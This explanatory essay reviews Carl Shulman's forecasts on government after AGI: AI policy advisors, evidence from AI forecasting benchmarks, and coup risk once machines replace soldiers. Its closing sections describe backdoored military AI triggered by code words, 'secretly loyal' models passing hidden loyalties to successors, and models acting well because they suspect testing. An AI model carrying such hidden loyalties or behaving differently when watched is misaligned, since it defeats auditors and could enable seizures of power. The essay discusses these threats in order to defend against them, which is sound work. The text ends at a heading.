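# Carl Shulman's 2024 forecasts of government and society after AGI

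## What did Shulman predict, and how would AI advice change government?

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who writes about advanced artificial intelligence and threats to human survival. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have written about how people and digital minds might share a society. He also worked with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong to model how teams racing to develop AI might skimp on safety. He keeps a low profile and has explained much of his thinking about the future in long podcast interviews.

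One of those interviews, Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (2024), is about government after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Robert Wiblin interviewed Shulman for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which is produced by a career-advice nonprofit. The interview was released on 5 July 2024 as the second half of episode 191.

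Shulman probably spoke to 80,000 Hours around the start of 2024, about six months before the episode came out. He called the US executive order on AI of October 2023 "recent", described Elon Musk's chatbot Grok as new, and said a December 2023 preprint from the safety group Redwood Research had come out "just the other day".

Shulman's political forecasts rest on a premise from 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, where he asked what would follow if AI could match the best human professionals while using as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts. The electricity for an hour of work that now costs $100 or more would then cost less than a cent. AI systems would do almost all work, including the research that improves AI and, through robots, most physical labour. The world economy, which now takes about 15 years to double, might double in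 months.

Elections would not speed up to match the pace of change, so whichever government held power at the start might preside over all of it. Shulman compared this to fitting the Industrial Revolution into a single electoral cycle, as if a British prime minister who won in 1800 were still in office today.

### The forecasts and how sure he was

In most of the forecasts, Shulman describes what would happen to politics if AI reached a certain level. He dates only one of them and gives no numerical probabilities, so his wording is the main guide to his confidence.

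| Forecast | Date or condition | Confidence he expressed |
|---|---|---|
| The shift to an economy in which AI does almost all the work clearly begins | Within 20 years | More likely than not |
| AI makes very good science, forecasting and public understanding technically possible | Eventually | He saw no reason to doubt it |
| AI improves public understanding on balance, and people largely converge on empirical truth | Once AI advice is widespread | His best guess, though he thought the effect would be either much better or much worse than today |
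| AI advice brings very large improvements in policy and administration | If the people relying on it can verify that it is honest | It "could"; no number |
| Automated police and soldiers remove an old safeguard against coups | Once machines replace most security personnel | A direct consequence of automation; no number for coups themselves |
| Governments or believers use AI to fix their convictions in place | Most worrying where the state already manages opinion | A real possibility; no number |
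| A pause in AI development does most good late | When AI is close to automating AI research | Firm; he thought an early voluntary pause "probably bad on the merits" |
| Humanity avoids extinction and permanent global totalitarianism, and most people live well | None | More likely than not |

The last row gives his overall outlook, which a figure from an earlier interview makes more precise. In June 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that the chance of AI overthrowing the world's governments was "one in four or one in five", depending on the day he answered. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he then expected decades more to prepare. If the chance of a good outcome is better than even and the chance of forcible takeover is 20 to 25%, the chance of all other bad outcomes, including permanent dictatorship, is less than 30%. Shulman added that he would personally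 prefer AI to arrive 20 years later.

### How advice would change decisions

Shulman went into most detail on AI advisors, which are AI systems that officials, politicians or voters consult for forecasts and recommendations. He notes that governing largely involves thinking. Journalists, scientists, civil servants, politicians and voters gather information, guess at consequences and make decisions, and he expects cheap AI to make the largest difference in tasks like these.

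He also expects answers to change more in politics than in the hard sciences, even if political answers stay less certain. Engineers eventually find out whether a device works, but political questions often stay open after all the data are in, so people with an agenda can push the answer they want. For example, the most reasonable estimate might give a claim a 70% chance of being true, while one side talks and acts as though the chance were 100% and the other as though it were 0%. A government that had the 70% estimate could plan for both possibilities.

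Shulman thought AI would give governments better estimates for choosing policy and also raise state capacity, their ability to carry out their decisions. He imagined a president who badly wants a result but does not understand the technology and cannot find enough trusted experts to watch every office where the work might stall. AI advisors could end that shortage by reading all the field reports, finding the committee that is holding things up, and telling the president which rule to cancel or which official to replace.

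A law reserving decisions for humans might not do much to slow the shift towards relying on AI advice. Shulman pointed out in the first 80,000 Hours conversation that chief executives and politicians already sign papers their subordinates wrote, and that they could sign an AI's recommendations in the same way.

AI advice would also change what officials can be blamed for. Officials often avoid sensible risks because they would be blamed for a failure but not for the benefits they failed to deliver. Being able to cite a respected AI gives them some protection. Once everybody can see the same advice, as with HonestGPT, the public advisor Shulman imagined, officials also come under pressure to follow it, because a minister who overrides the best public estimate and turns out to be wrong looks much worse than one who had nothing to go on.

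These last steps require much wider trust in AI than the earlier ones. A leader can benefit from good private advice that nobody else believes, but HonestGPT can protect or embarrass an official only if voters, journalists and opponents accept its answer as the best available. They would have reason to hesitate. Shulman gave the example of a politician who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a proposal that suits OpenAI. These steps also depend on whether AI can forecast well enough and whether rival AIs would agree.

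### The COVID-19 example

Wiblin asked for a concrete case, and Shulman went through the pandemic from beginning to end.

He began years before the virus. The 1918 influenza had killed tens of millions of people, the SARS and MERS outbreaks had shown that coronaviruses were dangerous, and specialists expected another pandemic. He put the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and argued that spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. Spending breaks even when the loss multiplied by the reduction in risk equals the cost:

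reduction in annual risk = $100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.01, or one percentage point.

That condition is harder to meet if such pandemics are rarer. Two in roughly a century, in 1918 and 2020, suggest an annual chance of about 2%, so a $100 billion programme would have to halve the risk. Shulman also gave a more modest version, hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade, which is much easier to defend. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in ten years is about 18%, and spending $300 billion pays for itself if it cuts that chance by three percentage points. If the true loss was well above $10 trillion, smaller reductions in risk would justify either programme.

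As Shulman said, people didn't need AI to work any of this out, and many in public health already knew it. An AI advisor would have made the case harder for a finance ministry to dismiss.

Shulman's next example was Wuhan, where he said local officials may have held back bad news to protect their careers. He pictured national leaders with AI systems that read hospital reports and newspapers directly and forecast how an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the country and the party. Local officials would have an AI advisor that recommended raising the alarm, and they could point to that recommendation if their superiors were angry. If the warning had come early enough, governments might have stopped outgoing flights and traced contacts while containment was still possible.

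Shulman said the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own COVID-19 test and kept others from testing in the meantime. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services confirmed the first claim in *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). Public health laboratories could not verify some of the first kits, and the auditors found weaknesses in how the CDC developed them and controlled laboratory quality. They also credited the CDC with having a working test within two months of China publishing the virus's genome. The audit was about the kit's failure, so it does not settle whether the CDC blocked other tests.

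According to an internal CDC review described in KQED's news story *CDC Report*, laboratory officials knew that an early kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway. Since people inside the agency already knew about the problem, an AI advisor would have helped only by telling somebody with the authority and the motive to act. This is roughly what Shulman had in mind when he imagined a president overruling the CDC.

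Shulman's clearest example of how blame affects policy was the vaccine programme. Under Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration paid to manufacture vaccines in bulk before trials had finished. Shulman thought it should have spent at least ten times as much, and that European governments that haggled over price lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. A politician who buys a vaccine that fails has visibly wasted public money, but hardly anyone notices the deaths that a larger order would have prevented. A public estimate from HonestGPT would make those deaths as visible as the wasted money.

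He made a similar point about challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election. Shulman said an AI advisor would have told Trump that challenge trials could bring it forward by months, and would have warned him of likely obstacles, such as disputes over which version of the virus to use or a commission breaking for the weekend before reaching a decision.

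Shulman's last example was vaccine refusal. He imagined Grok, an AI that conservatives might trust because Musk's company built it, telling them that refusing vaccines was killing conservatives disproportionately and losing their side votes.

Apart from the faulty test, these episodes are Shulman's own account of events. He also chose them with hindsight, when most of the answers were known. An advisor in January 2020 would have offered probabilities, including for some outbreaks that later died out. Shulman counters that people who understood the new vaccine technology said at the time that development could go much faster than before, but too few of those in charge could tell them apart from everybody else.

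### Power, and who listens

Wiblin raised several objections. Some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run. People already believe strange things despite good evidence, so an AI with an excellent record might persuade few of them. Politics is also a contest for power. If Trump wanted a vaccine before election day, his opponents had reason to want it later, and they could have asked their own AI how to delay it.

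Shulman answered the first objection by noting that some people forecast political and social events better than others, so such forecasting is a skill. He pointed to people who already hold power as the ones who would listen. A president or party leader can use an AI that allies built or checked. Such leaders want to get results or please voters, and they can act on the advice without first convincing the public.

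That is plausible, but the vaccine example makes it look stronger than it is, because in that case helping the president win also meant protecting public health. An advisor that is good at keeping a leader in office is still useful to that leader when the leader's interests conflict with the public's, and in the extreme case it could help the leader stay in office unlawfully.

Shulman said that sabotage by an opposition party depends on voters blaming the wrong people. He recalled accusations that Republicans in Congress under President Obama created gridlock and then campaigned against it. With an AI advisor, a voter could ask which party would leave them better off in four years, and could separate the damage from a hurricane from the damage caused by a poor government response. He thought it would be enough if 5% of voters took such assessments seriously and switched sides based on them.

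If the other 95% of voters split evenly, a 5% bloc voting together decides the result by five percentage points, more than the popular-vote margin in most US presidential elections this century. Whether such a bloc exists is less clear. Shulman remarked that most people know little about policy, and that many who follow it closely enjoy hearing that their own side is right. The 5% would have to be interested enough to ask an AI for advice, and their political loyalties weak enough for them to act on it.

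By 2026 capable AI was common enough to give some idea of how people treat its advice. On the current trend, AI forecasters would be well beyond the best humans within about a year. In July the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he was pessimistic about whether such forecasters would improve public policy. He argued that governments already pursue policies that no honest expert supports, so one more expert on the other side may change little. He also saw intelligent, technically skilled people, including some who were building or investing in chatbots, post false claims every day that they could have quickly checked with a chatbot.

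He also caught himself discounting AI forecasts that were unwelcome to his own side. He asked two commercial AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. His own political movement was spending heavily on that goal. He decided that such systems probably weren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that his conclusion looked bad.

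Alexander's evidence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from social media, where people face few consequences for being wrong. It bears mainly on how Shulman expected the public to respond. A finance minister defending a budget has stronger reasons to check than someone arguing online, and Shulman's prediction didn't require everyone to listen. Still, he expected that visible, reliable advice would make people ashamed to ignore it, and Alexander saw little sign of that among the people he was watching, even though they could easily get the advice.

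Alexander did see a slower way for AI advice to gain influence. Experts lost public trust after some bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and a run of good calls by AI might gradually rebuild the habit of deferring to expertise. AI forecasts have some advantages over human ones: they are cheap, they carry recognisable brand names, and the public may accept an oddly precise figure such as 11% from a machine when it would sound fake from a person. On that view, Shulman could be right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed.

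### What governments have measured so far

Civil servants have begun to use AI at work, and British departments have published three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. The most careful is the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and gave licences to 3,549 central office staff, but not to frontline workers such as those in job centres. The evaluators surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, then adjusted the results for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI.

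Users saved an estimated 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. They also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than the comparison group did on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. All of these figures are self-reported. Nobody took measurements before the trial, and many participants had volunteered.

The other two evaluations had no comparison group. The government reported to UK Parliament (2025) on an experiment with 20,000 civil servants that ran from September to December 2024 and examined satisfaction, effort, task quality and time spent on routine work. According to the Department for Work and Pensions, the reported saving was 26 minutes a day. Woolgar (2025) described a three-month trial at the Department for Business and Trade with 1,000 Copilot licences, which examined use, time saved, satisfaction and the accuracy of Copilot's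 output.

The evaluators measured more than time saved, but they didn't measure the quality of decisions. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions mostly used Copilot to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and find internal information. These tasks are very different from telling a minister which policy will fail, so a saving of 19 minutes a day is almost no evidence for or against Shulman's forecast.

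A real test would track the results of decisions. A department could attach AI forecasts to a random half of its comparable projects, record when officials overrode them, and later compare costs, delays and successful appeals between the two halves. The results would support Shulman's case if the advised projects went better and officials who ignored sound advice faced consequences, and would weaken it if the advice proved accurate but officials kept ignoring it without consequences.

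## Can AI forecast well enough, and be trusted widely enough, to settle political disputes?

An AI advisor is only useful to a minister if it can predict the consequences of a decision. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that language models were "not very good at it yet" and described how developers could train better ones.

### Training a forecaster on the past

Developers would start with a model whose training data stop at a known date, such as the end of 2021, and ask it what happened in 2022. Any language model can attempt this because it was trained to predict text. Developers can improve the answers by letting the model reason in writing, do research and write small programs to model the problem. They would then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the methods that led to accurate forecasts.

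Training a model to forecast takes a very large number of separate cases. Shulman suggested asking what will happen to each of a million workers over the next year. A recession would affect many of them at once, but most of what happens in one person's career reveals little about another's, so the model learns something new from each case.

Wars, recessions and elections are harder to learn from because there is only one history. Suppose developers take a model whose knowledge stops in 2002 and train it on whether there was a recession in 2008. The training makes the model more likely to predict a recession, and that also changes its answers about unemployment and health in the same years. If the developers then test it on unemployment, its forecasts will look better than they are because the training leaked part of the answer.

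Asking more questions about the same events doesn't help much. If the outcomes of 1,000 questions have an average correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as ten independent questions:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 9.9.

A million such questions would still be worth only about ten.

To get around this, Shulman proposes developing the model's reasoning on mostly independent cases and using the big historical events mainly to check the result. He expected a superintelligent, politically unbiased reasoner to do much better than today's macroeconomic forecasters, though it would learn far less than if it could study billions of planets with different economies. For the plan to work, skill at predicting careers must carry over to predicting wars. The historical check also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep whichever version did best on 2008 are gradually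 fitting their model to that year's events.

### Why one good forecast settles little

Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For Shulman's 70% claim, which one side treats as certain and the other as false, the expected scores are:

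- for 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- for 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30
- for 0%: 0.7 × 1² + 0.3 × 0² = 0.70

Someone who says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than either partisan's expected score. On any single claim, though, the side that said 100% has a 70% chance of getting the best score. The honest forecaster needs nearly 40 independent claims before their expected lead over that side is twice the standard error. An AI advisor would therefore need a long public record before ignoring its forecasts could become embarrassing.

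### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

AI forecasters are usually measured against superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' political predictions in the 1980s and found that specialists did barely better than chance. He later identified a smaller group of people with real skill. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

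In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Tests for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests therefore found no significant difference, but they don't show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

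Half the questions on ForecastBench come from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and AI matched superforecasters on those in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers these a better test of judgement because many are about one-off events. In July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

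On ForecastBench's index, a perfect oracle would score 100 and a forecaster who always answers 50% would score 50. By October, according to Harford, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. Harford rightly remarked that ordinary people and untuned models are both much closer to guesswork than to perfection, though nobody can score 100 on events that depend partly on chance. Without any adjustment for difficulty, a forecaster who correctly gave each of many claims like Shulman's a 70% chance would score only about 54.

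The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals and the ten best bots had 99 questions in common, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. They combined each group's answers into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. The bot team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

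*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals' lead shrank again in the summer, to 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the lead could easily be luck.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
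| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual professionals still did well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, although nine had done so in the spring.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. Astral Codex Ten noted in July that an AI from the company Preseen had come third in a recent Cup, and by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier, that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the matter.

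General-purpose models ranked lower. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet that came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. That put it in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

AI forecasting has improved faster than some well-known forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two years, which was much closer.

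### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone. They normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and the company cites experiments in which teams beat individuals. It also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the problems that decision-makers bring to it.

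The institute adjusts for the difficulty of questions asked at different times, but it admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In October Harford said the new human forecasts were still being gathered, and no results appear to have come out by early December.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores because people and bots compete there on the same questions. In July Good Judgment cited the large leads that professionals had held there, but the 2026 results have since removed most of that support. Good Judgment's point about discussion still stands, because the median of ten separate forecasts may differ from the forecast ten people would reach by arguing with one another.

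Another objection is that ForecastBench shows entrants market prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did reliably better after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison is a little harsh on the entries because it uses the market price from the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and each beat the market when tested on its own, without the correction.

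Weaker systems got most of their accuracy from the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Dominus calculates that copying the price would have scored about 70.9. This is awkward for Shulman, because an AI advisor is most valuable on policy questions that nobody is betting on. But the baseline models lacked the leading entrants' tools, so the best systems may do much better than these models when there is no price.

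The *Financial Times* ran into the same issue when it tested an AI forecaster on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters beat the market.

Superforecasters have also beaten a prediction market on elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported an average Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters across 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Those figures assumed that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still undecided, and the gap would have been wider if she lost. The comparison didn't include an AI, and 16 races on the same day in the same country are far from independent.

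### Will AI pull ahead?

Shulman expected AI forecasters to become much better than people. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They think skilled people already forecast these events nearly as well as the world's unpredictability allows.

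The gap between AI and human forecasters on Metaculus has shrunk from 20 points to almost nothing, which is consistent with both predictions. AI could be on course to overtake humans, as Shulman expects, or it could have nearly reached the ceiling on accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The scores also don't isolate political forecasting, because the tournaments mix politics with business, sport and science.

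It would be evidence for Shulman's view if AI clearly outperformed human teams over several seasons on new geopolitical questions, even when team members could talk to one another and use software. If AI kept improving at other work but its forecasts remained only about as good as those of good human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right. The size of any AI lead also matters, because a statistically significant advantage could still be too small to change a decision.

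Even with a clear lead, AI might not give better policy advice. A minister wants to know what will happen *if* the government adopts a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that the Forecasting Research Institute had found, about a year earlier, that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they expected a better measurement within a few months.

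A correct answer to a conditional question may not reveal what a policy causes. Alexander asks, for example, whether the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer might be yes simply because a bad economy helped them win. An AI could consider many combinations of circumstances and change only the election result in each, but nobody has shown how well that works.

The institute is trying to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This gives them the many histories that Shulman said the real world lacks, though a game is much simpler than a country.

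Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. Alexander notes that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Governments will want advice about AI during the period of rapid change that Shulman describes, when the past may be least useful as a guide.

### Would rival AIs agree?

Accuracy alone would not settle a political dispute, because each side could still suspect the other's AI of bias. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that whether different parties can trust an AI to be honest is potentially "an absolutely critical linchpin". He proposes that each side build or check its own AI.

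Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model to make accurate predictions. Each side would then use interpretability methods to examine its model's internal representation of what is really happening, and take its answers from that rather than from the model's statements. Shulman expects the answers to match, just as scientists of every religion agree that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago.

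A voter who can't follow the technical work could still notice that bitter opponents had reached the same answer. Politicians could no longer slant a conclusion through many small choices that nobody has time to check. Newspapers could report what truth-tracking AI had found alongside each party's claims, and misquoting it would be as easy to catch as inventing a source.

One reason for doubt is that rival AIs may agree because they share mistakes. Developers on both sides would probably train on much of the same text, so both models could pick up the same errors. Training a model to predict outcomes corrects such errors only when somebody records the outcomes accurately. If a government falsifies its crime figures, the model that best predicts the published figures will reproduce the falsehood. Shulman therefore needs interpretability methods that can examine the model's internal representations,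 since it may well represent the real crime rate separately from the official one.

Voters would also have to believe that each side had followed the procedure. Shulman concedes that a bystander without technical skill might not be able to tell an honest system from a fake. He proposes having people trusted by each faction help build and audit the models. If Grok told conservatives true things they didn't expect, and ChatGPT did the same for progressives, a divided society might move toward agreement.

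Fact-checks by chatbots on X, Musk's social network, provide a rough test. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied more than 1.6 million requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, for fact-checks. When both bots judged the same post, they agreed a little over half the time and gave opposite verdicts in about 14% of cases. Both rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts by Democratic-leaning ones, so Grok told many conservatives things they would not have wanted to hear.

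In an experiment by the same researchers, fact-checks from the bots made people's beliefs more accurate. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines. This is evidence against the hope that a chatbot's brand will lead people in both parties to accept its answers. It is weaker evidence against Shulman's full proposal, since neither company had trained its bot purely for predictive accuracy or read the answers from inside the model.

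Grok's record in 2025 also shows how easily a company can change what a chatbot tells people. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages, which xAI traced to instructions telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If the owner can rewrite the instructions overnight, a good forecasting record from last month may not apply to the system people are using now. Auditors would have to check the current system and keep checking it.

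Shulman's proposal therefore depends heavily on interpretability, and the methods are not yet good enough. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. His team was making better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company can use an imperfect monitor alongside other safeguards, but political opponents would need to agree on what a model believes about the question that divides them.

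AI forecasting companies already make a simpler comparison possible. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists experts' probabilities alongside AI forecasts and publishes the written reasoning from three competing systems, built by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Readers can see where the forecasts agree and later check which forecasts were right, but they can't tell whether the written reasoning produced the forecast.

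### From forecasts to philosophy

Shulman thought the same approach could help with philosophy and ethics, where no later event reveals the right answer. He would test rules of reasoning on questions whose answers people can check, then apply the rules that work to questions whose answers they can't check.

One such rule is to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Another is to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if the political sides were reversed. A third is to analyse the same data in every reasonable way and report the whole range of results. Shulman pointed to Registered Reports, in which a scientific journal accepts a study before its authors know the results. He said findings published this way hold up about as well as they should, while only around half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate.

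An AI could judge whether another AI had followed the rules, much as Anthropic used written principles to train its chatbot. Shulman wanted the rules to be few and simple so that nobody could build their preferred answers into them. Researchers would also train an AI to lie while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules whenever it succeeded. As a harder test, they could give an AI only what people knew in 1900 and see whether its reasoning led towards quantum mechanics.

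Shulman declined to name a present-day moral dispute that AI would resolve, because any example would offend somebody. His historical examples were the divine right of kings, which rested on a claim that God had actually given monarchs a mandate, and the exclusion of women from professions. Opponents of admitting women argued that women didn't want these jobs, which was no reason to ban them, and predicted social harm that didn't occur.

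In both cases people defended a moral position with claims about the world, and better evidence weakened that position. AI could plausibly speed up that process. But two people can agree on every fact about a policy and still disagree about how much to give up for liberty, equality or future generations. Rules that predict experiments well can expose contradictions in either person's view. If both views are consistent, there is no known right answer to check them against, and Shulman's method gives no reason to expect the two people's AIs to agree.

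## Could a government use AI to seize power or fix its ideology in place?

Political opponents who never agree about policy can still live under the same government if election losers accept the result. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that democracies avoid coups when each faction expects to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. The losing party expects the winners to treat it decently and, as Wiblin added, expects another chance at power later.

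Soldiers are the other safeguard. Democracies keep military commanders out of party politics and teach soldiers to accept civilian control, so a president who ordered the army to close the legislature could not count on it to obey. Replacing soldiers and police with machines could remove that doubt, because machines have whatever loyalties their makers give them.

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each has a 70% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is:

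0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

If a plotter needs ten officers to obey, and each independently has a 70% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten obey is about 3%. That figure is too low for real officers, who watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, but a plotter who has to win over ten people still risks one of them raising the alarm. If ten copies of one AI model replace the officers, and that model has a 70% chance of obeying, the copies will probably all respond the same way, so the chance that all ten obey is close to 70%.

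Fast growth would also make losing an election more serious. If the economy doubled every six months, it would double eight times in a four-year term, growing 256-fold, and the losers might reasonably doubt that the next election would still matter.

One response is to keep AI out of the security forces. Shulman saw the case for this, but he imagined a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, where an army without AI would be close to no army. Countries would also need a way to stop anyone who broke the ban.

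### Shulman's remedies

Human soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and Shulman wants automated forces to have the same duty. Wiblin pointed out that this conflicts with the usual advice that autonomous weapons should always follow human instructions. If every weapon follows the same general's instructions, that general can take over the country.

Shulman also wants the machines to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because a leader whose orders they refused could otherwise have technicians retrain them. He called this a much more demanding version of the written principles Anthropic used to train its chatbot. Designers would have to work out in advance, with AI help, what the machines should do in every kind of constitutional crisis.

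A governing party that wrote the machines' rules alone could exempt itself from them. Shulman would require broad agreement, such as a supermajority, to set or change the rules, and would have rival factions audit the machines together. He compared this to the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both main parties because neither would trust the other to referee. A supermajority requirement would stop a new government from rewriting good rules, but it would also make mistakes hard to fix, and the first rules for a new technology are likely to contain some.

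Shulman also suggested laws that let judges review suspected violations very quickly, since a coup by machines could be over long before a normal court case would end. This remedy depends on the first one, because a ruling works only if the machines obey it.

Shulman's last suggestion was to hold elections more often when technology is changing ten or a hundred times faster than usual. With six-month terms, the economy in the example above would double once between elections instead of eight times. Wiblin thought the United States would need a constitutional amendment for this. Britain's Parliament could shorten its own terms more easily, but he wasn't sure anything would stop a new majority from cancelling the early election.

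Shulman thought the legal and political changes would be especially hard to achieve, because politicians would have to see the need well in advance and institutions resist change. He hoped at least that several parties and countries would share authority over AI as it developed, so that no single faction could suddenly impose its will on the world.

### Hidden loyalties

A backdoor could defeat all of these remedies. It is a hidden disposition that makes a system switch behaviour or loyalty when it receives a secret signal. Even if rival parties agreed on good rules and the machines followed them in thousands of tests, the machines would still switch sides when somebody sent the signal. Shulman imagined a contractor giving a code word that makes the US military work for Google or Microsoft. He noted that a saboteur at Boeing would have much less to gain. A president could also use a backdoor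 against a congress.

Shulman doubted that inspectors could reliably find a hidden backdoor. If the CIA had hidden backdoors in Windows, he said, Russian or Chinese security agencies might find one and stop trusting the product, but they couldn't be sure of finding them all. Sharing the source code doesn't solve the problem, since people have deliberately slipped vulnerabilities into open-source software. Detailed records of how developers built a system help, because they give a saboteur more chances to make a mistake.

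Shulman encouraged research on finding backdoors and making them harmless. Developers might give a purchased model extra training that limits how it reacts to a hidden signal, or have several systems vote on each action. He thought governments should want to pay for this work whatever they believe about coups, since no army wants weapons that a supplier can secretly control.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a threat that is harder to detect, a model with a "secret loyalty". Unlike a model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only in response to a few chosen signals, a secretly loyal model works for its hidden master all the time and judges for itself when to act. Auditors may therefore have no code word to search for.

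The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that person, and those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors. By the time an army inspected the weapons it was buying, the loyalty could be several generations old. If one company were far ahead, there might be nobody outside it with the skill to check for it.

Auditors do better when they can see how developers trained a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and others in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

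### Who decides which orders are illegal?

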